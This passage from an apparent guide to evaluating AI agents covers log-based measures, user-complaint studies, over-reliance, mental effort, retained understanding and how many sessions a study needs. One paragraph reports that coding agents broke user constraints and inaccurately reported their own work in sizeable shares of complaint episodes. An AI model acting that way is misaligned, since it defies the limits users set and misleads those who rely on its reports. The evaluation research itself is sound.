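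Neither rate shows whether an agent has good judgement. If 30 of 1,000 turns need a question, an agent that asks in exactly those 30 has the same 3% rate as one that asks in 30 others. Interruptions are just as ambiguous, since a user who never interrupts may be satisfied or may not be watching. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone.

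An evaluator could use logs to score how well an agent judges when to ask a clarifying question. The evaluator would sample turns, including those where the agent didn't ask, and show people only the information the agent had at that point. People would mark whether the agent should have asked, and the evaluator could then calculate the precision and recall of its decisions to ask.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what users complained about in 20,574 coding sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Of 16,118 episodes in which a user corrected or objected to the agent, the agent broke a constraint in 38%, misread the user's intention in 27% and reported its own work inaccurately in 23%. An episode could fall into more than one category. In 44% of the episodes with a misread intention, the user had left something important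 out of the request.

These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. They leave out users who fix or discard the work without complaining. They also leave out users who believe a false report, so the 23% probably understates how common inaccurate reporting is.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows why comparing agents through logs is risky. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users whom a model rated as novices at the task had verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. An agent popular with experts could therefore look much better than an identical one popular with beginners. Success counted as verified if the transcript contained evidence such as passing tests, because Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

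### Effort, trust and understanding

Some effects on the user don't appear in the finished work or the log. The November 2026 framework in *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* proposes five measures for an analyst who designs charts with an agent:

- whether the pair does better than either could alone;
- how many interventions the analyst needs to make;
- whether the analyst accepts good proposals and rejects bad ones;
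- whether the agent needs less correction in later sessions;
- the analyst's sense of control, trust and mental effort, measured by questionnaire.

The first is a strict test. If the sales manager alone would leave eight bad merges, the agent alone five, and the two together six, the agent has helped her, but the pair fails the test because the agent does better alone. An evaluator needs results from each working alone, which adds to the cost.

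The third measures whether trust matches reliability. Over-reliance is the share of bad proposals the person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of good ones they reject.

The researchers tested the first four measures on a simulated analyst and didn't test the questionnaire. They set how readily the analyst accepted proposals, and the reliance measure recovered that setting. This shows the calculations work, but not that they measure anything useful about people. In addition, the fourth measure concerns what the agent remembers, not what the person has learned.

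Questionnaires can miss how much mental effort a task takes. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (November 2026), White, Rose and colleagues had 20 students read short Java programs with and without a chatbot. Every few seconds a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more mental effort. Reaction times were 11.2% longer with the chatbot, but the students' ratings of their workload didn't change. The researchers excluded periods when students were typing, because typing would have slowed their responses anyway. The same method could compare two agents, though it suits a laboratory better than an ordinary working day.

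To measure retained understanding, the evaluator has to test people after the agent has finished. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from any snippets in the questions. They then added features with only the chatbot to help. They were not told about either test in advance.

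People who used the agent built more accurate games but understood their code much less. They did no worse at adding features, apparently because they started from better code. They recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent, so it would have scored better on a satisfaction survey. For the customer database, the evaluator could test the manager's understanding a week later by asking her which rule the agent used for duplicates and having her predict what it would do with a new pair.

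### How many sessions to run

Suppose one agent succeeds in 60% of sessions and another in 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the agents are equal, the number of sessions per agent is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.45}{0.01} \approx 353.$$

That makes 706 sessions for two agents. If each lasts an hour, paying participants would cost about $35,000 at METR's lower rate and $106,000 at its higher one. If the evaluator instead asks ordinary users whether the agent succeeded, and 5% answer, the study needs about 7,000 sessions per agent. With only 50 sessions per agent, the second agent would have to succeed about 84% of the time for the study to have the same chance of detecting a difference.

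The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions by the same person tend to have similar results. If each person does four sessions with one agent, and the correlation between those sessions is 0.1, the number of sessions needed rises by 30% to about 459 per agent. Recruiting more people is therefore better than giving the same people more tasks.

Having each person use both agents can reduce the number of people needed. If 20% of people succeed only with the better agent and 10% only with the other, about 227 people are enough, or 454 sessions. Each person needs a different task for each agent, because they would learn from doing the same task the first time. The evaluator should also vary which task and which agent come first.

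Measures that produce many readings per person need fewer people. White and colleagues calculated that their 20 students gave an 80% chance of detecting a 5.9% change in reaction time. An evaluator with only 20 participants can therefore learn something about how hard an agent makes its users work, but almost nothing about a ten-point difference in success.
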